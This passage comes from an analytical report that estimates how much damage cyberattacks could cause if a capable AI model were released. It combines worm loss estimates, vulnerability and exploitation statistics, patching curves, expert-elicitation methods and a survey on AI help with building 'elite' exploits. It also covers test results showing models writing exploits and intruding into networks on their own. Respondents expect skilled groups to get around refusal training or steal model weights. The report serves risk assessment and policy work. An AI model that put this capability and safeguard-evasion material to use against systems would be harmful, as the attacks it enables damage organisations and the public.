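- WannaCry infections were doubling every 1.2 hours. Eight more hours at that rate, with no computers repaired in advance, would have meant 24 million infections and $210 billion in damage.
- If NotPetya had cost every country 0.5% of its GDP, the total would have been $408 billion.
- If NotPetya had destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion. The report prints $25 billion, which does not match its own inputs.

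They think the two larger figures are too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new victims and defenders disconnect their systems. A company that has already shut down because 10% of its computers failed loses little more when the other 90% fail. After comparing these results with an insurer's scenarios of $85–193 billion, they conclude that the worst versions could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. Security has improved since then, and they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today.

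When an analyst fits a tail to loss records, the largest loss depends partly on luck and partly on which old figures the analyst believes. If the tail index is 0.8 and NotPetya is the only $10 billion event since 1998, an event above $100 billion should happen about once in 180 years. However, some lists of past attacks put the SoBig and MyDoom worms of 2003 and 2004 at $65 billion and $67 billion. Accepting those figures would shorten the interval to about 20 years. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if such early estimates were at least ten times too high. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

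### Attackers who did not have the model

Past incidents are a better guide to the size of future losses than to their number. A shipping company that cannot use its computers for ten days loses about the same amount whoever attacked it, and an AI release does not change how much the company has to lose. Past incidents are still an imperfect guide to size, because a capable model could help attackers avoid mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch or find flaws that nobody has fixed.

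The number of attacks depends on what attackers can do, and every incident in these records happened before they had the new model. The two 2017 worms show how quickly a new capability can change the rate. Both used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and by the end of June both worms had spread around the world. A forecast based on the attack rate in the years just before the leak would not have predicted either worm.

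To predict how many attacks would follow a release, an analyst needs evidence of how attackers respond when new vulnerabilities and exploits become available to them. Better data on ordinary attacks would not provide that evidence. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, write that estimating the likelihood of a loss "remains largely qualitative", even though researchers have studied loss sizes widely. Their system used 12 weeks of monitoring data from 110,924 machines to predict which ones would have a security incident in the following week, and it ranked them well. But such a forecast relies on attackers continuing to behave as they did recently.

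## From software flaws to losses: using exploitation rates

A software flaw causes losses only after someone finds it, someone writes a working exploit, and an attacker uses that exploit on a computer whose owner has not installed the fix. Researchers collect data on most of these steps, so an analyst can estimate a rate for each one, ask how a new model would change it, and multiply the rates to calculate a loss.

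### The formula

Expected yearly loss = V × w × a × S × h × D × L

| Symbol | Meaning | Where data come from |
|---|---|---|
| V | Flaws disclosed in a year | The CVE list |
| w | Share that somebody turns into a working exploit | Collections of published exploits |
| a | Share of those that attackers use | Catalogues of exploited flaws, EPSS |
| S | Systems running the affected software | Internet scans |
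| h | Chance per day that attackers break into an unpatched system | Very little |
| D | Average days a system stays unpatched once the exploit exists | Time-to-exploit and patching studies |
| L | Loss per compromised system | Breach reports, surveys |

How soon an exploit arrives affects the loss estimate through D. Let u(t) be the share of systems still unpatched t days after disclosure. If the exploit arrives on day T, D is the sum of u(t) over every day from T to the end of the period. For example, if half of all systems are unpatched on each of ten days, D is five days. An earlier exploit adds days to the start of the sum, when u(t) is highest.

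The formula works only while attackers reach a small share of the vulnerable systems. Beyond that, it would count some victims twice.

### Flaws, exploits and attacks

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026, against about 48,150 in all of 2025. In February, FIRST, an association of security teams, had predicted only about 59,400 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (*FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Its June revision to about 66,000 was still far too low.

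Exploits are harder to count. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of their total for 2025. Their most common reason for rejecting a code repository was that it contained no exploit. Some of the rejected repositories were AI-written fakes. A raw count of repositories would therefore make w too high.

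The standard reference for real attacks is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, in which CISA, the US cyber defence agency, lists flaws that attackers have definitely used. VulnCheck and Google keep their own counts. The figures below come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026); its predecessor, Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*; KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026); and Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). For VulnCheck and Google, the last column compares monthly averages.

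| Who counts | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Exploited flaws, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 495 in six months | 12% |
| CISA | 224 | 324 by 27 November | 45% |
| Google | 127 | 141 in eight months | 67% |

All three counts are too low. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers as bait and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Security companies that record any exploitation activity, including attempts, get much larger numbers. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* mentions more than 18,000 exploited flaws, and Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports such activity for about 6% of published flaws.

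VulnCheck's equivalent is 1.4%, but this is the number of flaws of any age that attackers first used in early 2026, divided by the number of flaws published in that period, so the two groups differ. Choosing one figure over the other changes w × a by a factor of four.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every flaw on the CVE list a probability that attackers will try to use it in the next 30 days. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of flaws that attackers will try to use in that period. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes the June 2026 version, which scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

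That is good enough for deciding what to patch first, but EPSS is less helpful for forecasting the effects of a model's release, because its developers fit it to past attacks. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) also found that EPSS failed as an early warning for a sample of flaws in CISA's catalogue.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

Published estimates of the time from disclosure to attack range from less than zero, meaning the attack came before disclosure, to nine months, and they use different data. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* draws on the company's incident investigations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites the Zero Day Clock, a website that matches flaws with exploits. Rapid7, a security company, used newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores, and Heaton (2026), in *The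 vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, used 1,656 entries in CISA's catalogue.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Mean time from patch to exploitation | −7 days |
| IAPS | Average time from disclosure to exploitation, April 2026 | 20 hours |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA listing, 2025 | 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to first evidence of attack | 80 days |
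| Cyentia | Time by which half of exploited flaws see a first attack | 139 days |
| Heaton | Median time from publication to CISA listing | 272 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from which flaws each source includes. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months before disclosure can pull a mean below zero. Studies of newly disclosed flaws leave out flaws that attackers start exploiting three years later. Heaton includes those, but CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack.

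The Zero Day Clock's average time from disclosure to exploitation was 2.3 years for 2018. Grouping flaws by year of disclosure would produce part of the fall since then even if attackers had not become faster, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 can appear in an April 2026 count only if attackers used it within four months.

The full distribution of times from publication to first exploitation is more useful for the formula than any average. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count, attackers had used 23% by the day of publication, another 15% within a month and 32% later in the first year. The remaining 30% had been public for more than a year when attackers first used them. The median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share used by publication day also fell, from 29% to 23%.

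Data on patching are better. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyses over a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. For critical flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, 85.2% of affected machines were unpatched when CISA listed the flaw, 63.0% a week later, 33.1% after three weeks and 11.9% after 90 days.

Estimates of typical patching speed also depend on the method. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days from detection to repair. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (Tenable, 2026) puts the median in Verizon's annual breach report at 43 days, up from 32. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a study by the credit-rating company Moody's with a median of 87 days. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest machines take to patch, and these contribute a large part of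 D. Industrial systems are patched even more slowly. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations patched theirs monthly or more often.

### Three weeks or three days

The example below uses Qualys's patching curve and invented values for almost everything else. It treats the day of CISA's listing as the day of disclosure, joins the curve's four points with straight lines and stops at day 90.

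- People disclose 100,000 flaws in a year. Somebody writes a working exploit for 10% of them, and attackers use 14% of those exploits, which makes 1,400 exploited flaws.
- Each flaw affects 10,000 systems.
- Attackers break into 0.01% of the unpatched systems each day, at a loss of $50,000 each.

If exploits arrive on day 21, D is 15.5 days, which is the average of 33.1% and 11.9% multiplied by the remaining 69 days. Attackers then compromise about 15.5 systems per flaw (10,000 × 0.01% × 15.5). Over 1,400 flaws, that is about 21,700 systems and $1.09 billion in losses.

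The last column of the table replaces the steady attacks with a single burst, in which attackers break into 0.5% of unpatched systems on the day the exploit arrives and then stop.

| Exploit arrives | Unpatched that day | D | Loss, steady attacks | Loss, single burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 21 | 33% | 15.5 days | $1.09 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Day 3 | 76% | 25.0 days | $1.75 billion | $2.65 billion |
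| Day 0 | 85% | 27.4 days | $1.92 billion | $2.98 billion |

Moving exploits from day 21 to day 3 raises the loss by 61%, or $665 million, if attacks are steady, and more than doubles it if they come in a burst. Moving them from day 3 to day 0 adds only about another 10%, because few people patch in the first three days.

The result also depends on where the calculation stops. Abbasi reports that about 9% of cases stay open indefinitely. Counting that 9% as open until the end of the year adds about 25 days to D in every row and reduces the increase caused by faster exploits from 61% to 24%. Old flaws do attract attacks, and Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts were aimed at flaws more than ten years old.

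Finding flaws that nobody else knows about can matter more than writing exploits quickly. If attackers use a flaw for a month before a patch exists, every affected system is exposed for all 30 days, which adds up to more exposure than in the 90 days after the patch is released.

### What tests measure

A capable model could raise V by finding more flaws, raise w and bring T forward by writing exploits, and raise a and h by carrying out intrusions. Tests give separate evidence on each ability.

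The evidence is strongest for writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). In many of these benchmarks, the model is given a description of a known flaw and has to write the exploit. One of them, ExploitGym, switches off the standard protections that an attacker would have to get past on a real machine.

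Mythos Preview's effect on the discovery of flaws is harder to judge. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

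The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could carry out a whole intrusion on a simulated company network. According to IAPS, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The evaluators concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help. This result is relevant to how much labour attackers need, which none of the catalogues records.

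None of these scores converts directly into a rate. A model that writes exploits for twice as many flaws in a benchmark might increase w to much less than double, because attackers need only one good way into a network and may already have one.

### What attackers have done so far

The observed changes are smaller than the test results would suggest. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in published flaws to AI-assisted searching. Exploitation has not kept pace. Talos, Cisco's security unit, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already used one of them.

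These numbers imply that the extra flaws were much less dangerous than earlier ones. If they had been exploited at the old rate, additions would also have risen by 105%. Additions rose by only 37%, so each extra flaw came with about a third as many as an earlier flaw (37 ÷ 105). Some of the gap may close later, since attackers often take months or years to use a flaw. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) offers another reason for the gap: the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved.

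VulnCheck also combined two lists of flaws that people found with AI, 1,061 in all. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for flaws in general. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. The comparison is also uneven because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that had been public for over a year, and few AI-found flaws are that old. Without those attacks, the general rate is about 1.0%, so attackers may be slightly more likely to use AI-found flaws than VulnCheck's comparison suggests.

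Much of what AI finds has not reached the public CVE list. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, the programme through which companies used Mythos to search their software. By the middle of the year, VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. VulnCheck concludes that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery so far.

The same numbers are also consistent with a backlog. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, but others are probably waiting for someone to check and fix them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes bug bounty programmes, including curl's, shutting down because reports arrived faster than staff could handle them. Statistics on exploited CVEs exclude flaws that have no CVE number. Attackers with the same model could search for those flaws while every affected system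 was still unpatched.

Organizations are also struggling to install fixes. In Abbasi's data, the number of cases still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw grew from 31 million to 184 million in four years. In the last of those years, the share still open at four weeks rose from 27% to 35%, although the median repair did not get slower. Verizon's researchers blame this overload more than AI for the rise in exploitation, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. A release that doubled the number of patches could therefore raise u(t) even if attackers never used the model.

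Attackers appear to be getting faster. Google researchers quoted by Greig attribute the 2026 rise in exploited flaws to attackers quickly developing exploits for published flaws, rather than to a large number of unknown ones. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which shows what the patch repaired. That would bring T forward without changing V.

Direct evidence of attackers using AI is mixed. According to a summary by the blogger jcmunera, Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 people or groups that Anthropic had penalised for misusing Claude up to February 2026, and rated fewer than 1% of them a high or critical risk. But IAPS describes one attacker who reportedly used AI to break into hundreds of servers at nine Mexican government organisations in under two months. The misuse in the study and the attack in Mexico both predate Mythos.

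### From counts to dollars

The easiest mistake is to multiply numbers that have different units. Qualys and Abbasi count each flaw on each machine as one case, but most figures for L are for a whole organisation, such as the $15 million ransom that the casino company Caesars paid in 2023, which Surnow cites. Multiplying Abbasi's 184 million open cases by even the $50,000 in the example gives $9.2 trillion, but one company can have thousands of open cases and suffer only one incident, or none.

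Averages over flaws are almost as misleading. Cyentia found that half of exploited flaws never show up at more than 0.02% of organisations, while fewer than 5% reach more than one organisation in ten. Suppose half reach 0.02%, 45% reach 1% and 5% reach 10%. The top 5% then account for just over half of all organisations attacked, and the bottom half for about 1%. Loss sizes are skewed too, which concentrates the damage further. A release might therefore add little damage if it led attackers to hundreds of extra flaws in obscure website plug-ins, but could add billions if it led them to just one in software that everybody runs.

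Undercounting matters less if the analyst uses the formula only for the percentage change and takes baseline losses from another source. If catalogues miss the same share of exploited flaws with and without the model, the error cancels. Tenable reports that 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data began with an exploited flaw. Applying that share to the $200 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimated for businesses and the public sector gives a baseline of about $62 billion a year. The 24% and 61% increases from the example would then add about $15 billion and $38 billion a year.

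Those figures are rough because they are based on shares of breaches rather than shares of losses. They are also probably too high as estimates of the effect of faster exploit-writing alone. Attackers already use almost a quarter of exploited flaws on or before the day they are published, and writing exploits faster would not change those cases.

The harder problem is that every past rate reflects a shortage of skilled attackers. They may have left most flaws alone because the flaws were useless, in which case a release would change little. But if they lacked the time to try them, a model that does this work could raise a and h well above anything in the records, and an estimate based on the 1.4% rate would be much too low.

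Attackers also need time and ways to profit once they are inside. In the example, faster exploits raise the number of compromised systems from about 21,700 to 35,000. If criminals could negotiate ransoms or sell data for only 25,000 of them, the total loss would be $1.25 billion, and the marginal damage would be about $163 million instead of $665 million. Some of the new intrusions might also replace ones that would have happened anyway, because a gang that breaks in through a software flaw no longer needs to steal a password. How much a release would change the number of systems criminals can profit from depends on how many people take up this kind of crime and how much of their work the model can do. Catalogues of software flaws don't include data on either.

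## Asking experts and forecasters

Nobody has records of how many people would attempt serious cyberattacks if a new model could do the hardest parts for them. Analysts who need a number like that ask specialists, people with a good record of predicting events, or both. GovAI used a structured way of doing this, called expert elicitation, to estimate how much more damage computer worms would do if AI could write the most powerful exploits. The median answers imply an increase of $2 billion to $52 billion a year, depending on who answered and how the researchers asked the question.

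### Questions, ranges and second thoughts

A question for experts has to be as specific as the estimate. An analyst might ask, "If the developer publishes the weights on 1 January, what is the probability that a single attack causes at least $10 billion in damage by the end of the year?" The analyst then asks the same question assuming the developer does not publish them, and subtracts the second probability from the first.

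The subtraction isolates the effect of the condition less well when the condition describes what AI can do. An expert who has to assume that AI can already write excellent exploits will also infer that AI has progressed faster than expected, and may change other parts of the forecast as a result.

Analysts usually ask for a range as well as a best guess. A common format is three numbers: a low one that the loss has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose two experts both give $2 billion as the middle number, but the first gives $4 billion as the high number and the second gives $200 billion. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the first expects an average loss of $2.2 billion and the second about $100 billion, a difference that their best guesses alone would not show.

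In the Delphi method, people answer alone, read each other's answers and reasons with the names removed, and then answer again. Murray and colleagues used it for their nine attack models. The second round lets people correct misunderstandings, and anonymity makes them less likely to defer to the most senior person in the group. But answers can converge without becoming more accurate, so the first-round answers are worth keeping.

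### When one expert fears a huge loss

The analyst then has to combine the answers. Suppose five experts estimate how much a release would add to yearly losses. Four say $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion. The fifth sees a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster and no added damage otherwise, which is an expected loss of $100 billion.

| Way of pooling | All five experts | Without the fifth |
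|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | $3 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Geometric mean (multiply the answers and take the fifth or fourth root) | $5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Mean | $22.2 billion | $2.75 billion |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is the mean. The median would still be $3 billion if the fifth expert had said $6 billion, so it leaves out information about the tail that a release decision may depend on. But the mean would fall by four-fifths if that expert changed a probability from 1% to 0.1%, and few people can reliably tell the two apart. It is best to publish all five answers and find out what the fifth expert is worried about.

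### Weighting experts by their test results

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used test questions about past changes in food prices to weight experts' predictions of future changes.

The method has four steps:

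1. Each expert gives the three numbers described above for every test question. They divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
2. The analyst calculates a calibration score from the shares of true values that fell in each band.
3. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges every time.
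4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a minimum get no weight.

The calibration score is

C = P(χ² ≥ 2q × Σ s ln(s/p))

Here q is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a band, p is the share that should have fallen in it, and the sum runs over the four bands. χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

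With ten test questions, and the true values split as evenly as possible between the high and low bands, the scores look like this:

| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.014 |

Going from four misses to five cuts the score to about a seventh of its value, and bad luck on a single question could easily cause the extra miss. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated and that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments. The formula also assumes that the test questions are independent, which questions about ransomware and data breaches in the same year are not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical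 Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens compared the method against equal weights in 45 studies, and the method did better in 44. But they scored the results using the same formula and questions that had set the weights, so this is weaker evidence that the weights help than the 44 wins suggest.

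For cyber damage, an analyst could ask experts how many flaws CISA will add to its catalogue next quarter, or what losses the FBI will report for the year. Good answers would show that an expert follows the field and knows the limits of their knowledge, but they would be much weaker evidence of how well that expert can judge a $100 billion attack.

### GovAI's worm study

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They considered only worms that destroy or encrypt data and cannot change their own code after release. This excludes the kind of adaptive worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated on a simulated network, according to Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026).

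Their main claim is that one task holds most attackers back: building what they call an elite exploit. This is an exploit that needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high degree of control and works on more than ten million systems. They estimate that one costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, and brokers pay millions of dollars for them. The survey asked respondents to compare two situations:

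- **Baseline:** AI improves no further.
- **Uplift:** a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Thirteen superforecasters (people who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts answered in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and four experts answered in December and January. Before answering, participants read a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities.

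The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, it multiplies capability (Cᵢ, the probability that such an attacker could build and launch a worm within a year) by willingness (Wᵢ, the probability that at least one of them would do so if able). It then combines the classes and multiplies by the damage D:

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − C₁W₁)(1 − C₂W₂) … (1 − C₅W₅)] × D

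The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one class attacks. The model counts only the first major worm of the year because that attack would change what follows, either by frightening defenders into action or by inspiring imitators. Halstead and Righetti supplied D themselves, using their range of $10–150 billion for a worm released today, although one chapter puts the lower end at $1 billion.

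### Who would launch a worm

The three groups of estimators agreed that almost any hobbyist or professional class would contain somebody willing to launch a worm. They disagreed about everyone else:

| Attacker | Estimated number | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
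| Team of 10, such as a criminal gang | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State with a team of 100, such as North Korea | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State with a team of 1,000, such as Russia | about 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figure for gangs is low because no criminal group is known to have launched a worm meant to cause damage across whole countries, though some have had the skill to launch destructive worms. A gang that attracts that much attention risks arrest, even in a country that usually tolerates it. The group behind the 2008 Conficker worm infected so many computers that it never dared to use them for a major attack.

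Multiplying each group's median answers for capability and willingness gives a rough probability of a worm in a year with no further AI progress:

| Attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and lone professionals | under 0.1% | about 0 | under 0.1% |
| Teams of 10 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| States with teams of 100 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| States with teams of 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
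| Any of them | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Two major worms between 2009 and 2025 give a historical rate of about 13% a year. The experts' total is three times that, mostly because of the leading states, while nearly half of the superforecasters' total comes from criminal gangs. The experts and superforecasters would recommend quite different precautions, because safety filters might stop some gangs but would do little against Russia.

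The uplift condition most directly changes the row for lone professionals. Using Halstead and Righetti's numbers, raising these professionals' chance of building an exploit from 0.1% to 25% gives a 1.7% yearly chance of a worm from that class (25% × 8% × 85%). The 8% is the chance that a professional who already has the exploit can finish the rest of the worm. The median expert put that chance at 0%, so using the experts' median, the same change adds nothing unless AI also helps with the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably would, since both kinds of work depend on general coding ability.

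The condition also fits the model badly. The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so 25% becomes a one-in-four chance that every professional can build an elite exploit and a three-in-four chance that none can. But under the condition, a quarter of them definitely can. If 8% of that quarter could finish the worm, between 200 and 2,000 people could launch one. If one professional in 1,000 is willing, the chance that somebody is both willing and able would be between 18% and 86%, instead of 1.7%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

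### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti conclude from the model that the uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk without breaking it into parts. The baseline probabilities below are the study's uplift figures divided by its reported increases.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts: baseline | Experts: uplift | Superforecasters: baseline | Superforecasters: uplift |
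|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled, and total expected damage rose two- to fivefold. Both groups therefore thought elite exploits were an important obstacle for attackers.

In dollars, the uplift implied by the second question is roughly ten times that implied by the first. Halstead and Righetti assumed that a worm in the first row would cost $10–100 billion, which made the baseline expected damage $2.4 billion a year for the experts and just under $1 billion for the superforecasters. Multiplying these baselines by 3.5 and 3 implies that the uplift adds about $6 billion and $2 billion. In the second row, it adds $52 billion and $23 billion.

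Small probabilities of enormous losses probably explain part of the gap. To get the totals, the researchers asked for the probability that the year's damage would fall in each of several bands. The median superforecaster gave 35% to the band from $100 million to $1 billion and 0.1% to the band from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. At the midpoint of each band, the 35% adds about $0.2 billion to the expected loss and the 0.1% adds $5.5 billion, more than half of the $10 billion baseline. A respondent who wrote 0.1% to mean "almost impossible" could have added billions of dollars to the expected loss without intending to.

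Halstead and Righetti call the baseline totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. The multipliers are more consistent. A three- to fivefold increase in that average would add $2–4 billion a year.

### Safeguards and a four-month head start

The first survey also asked how two other policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm, compared with open-weight release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce it. Individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected only a small effect.

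One policy was to keep the model on the developer's servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Respondents thought this would mostly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. They expected skilled groups to get around the refusals, and many worried that somebody would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Some pointed out that a developer watching for misuse would struggle to tell criminals from security researchers.

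The real benefit of this policy's safeguards is probably smaller than respondents estimated, because they had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best one of August 2024. In an appendix, Halstead and Righetti estimate that open models are only about six months behind the frontier. Attackers who can download a model nearly as good have less reason to try to get around refusals.

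The other policy gave defenders a head start. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters would get the unrestricted model, while everyone else used the guarded version. After four months, the developer would publish the weights. Several respondents doubted four months was long enough, since defenders have so much software to check. Others thought publishing the weights would cancel much of the benefit.

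The figures in the study support the first doubt. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws, found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the ones it reported in 2021. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of popular software install a fix within two weeks to three months. If installation takes three months, writing and installing a fix takes about 142 days, nearly three weeks longer than the head start, even if defenders find the flaw on the first day. If installation takes two weeks, the total is about 67 days, which leaves defenders less than two months to find the flaw.

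The head start might still help in the longer run, because developers can use the model to check new software before selling it. Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to appear after six to twelve months, as new versions replace old ones. They think the danger is greatest in the first three months after a capable model's release, when fixes exist but many people have not installed them.

### How reliable the answers are

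Four experts answered the second survey, which supplied the capability and willingness figures. Even if they had been chosen at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the profession's median answer lay outside the range of theirs. But Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on earlier drafts of the report. A similar survey on biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, had 46 experts and 22 forecasters.

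Agreement between respondents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all read the same briefing. It was a shortened version of a report arguing that elite exploits are the main obstacle, and the respondents then agreed that they were. The report's own estimates are not an independent check either, because they were moved towards the survey's answers where the evidence was ambiguous, as it was for criminal gangs' ability to build exploits.

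Unlike in a Delphi study, respondents could not discuss their answers with each other and revise them. No one will be able to score most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the results as a guide to the order of magnitude.

The answers also predate Mythos. According to the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the uplift condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029 (a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030). In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos had produced working exploits 181 times in a test on Firefox flaws, compared with twice for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. None of the exploits Anthropic demonstrated met every part of the elite definition, and skilled teams with large budgets ran the tests. Still, Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight Mythos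 without safeguards would meet the condition, and they say the forecast dates now look conservative.

Survey respondents had to assume that the capability existed, so a wrong date does not make their damage estimates wrong. But a baseline in which AI stays at its 2025 level no longer describes the world without a release.

### How well people have predicted AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's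 *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Good general forecasters are therefore not a safe substitute for specialists on AI capabilities, even if they are better at judging how often states start wars.

Later forecasts were closer, except on hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, covering AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62%, but the best model scored 82%. Many respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish a high score on a hacking test.

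Forecasters who underestimate AI capabilities may not underestimate the damage too. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, looked at a forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures of AI. If worms follow the same pattern, the ability to build elite exploits will arrive earlier than the survey suggests, but the damage will grow more slowly than the ability. Raising every figure to correct for past underestimates could therefore make the damage estimate less accurate.

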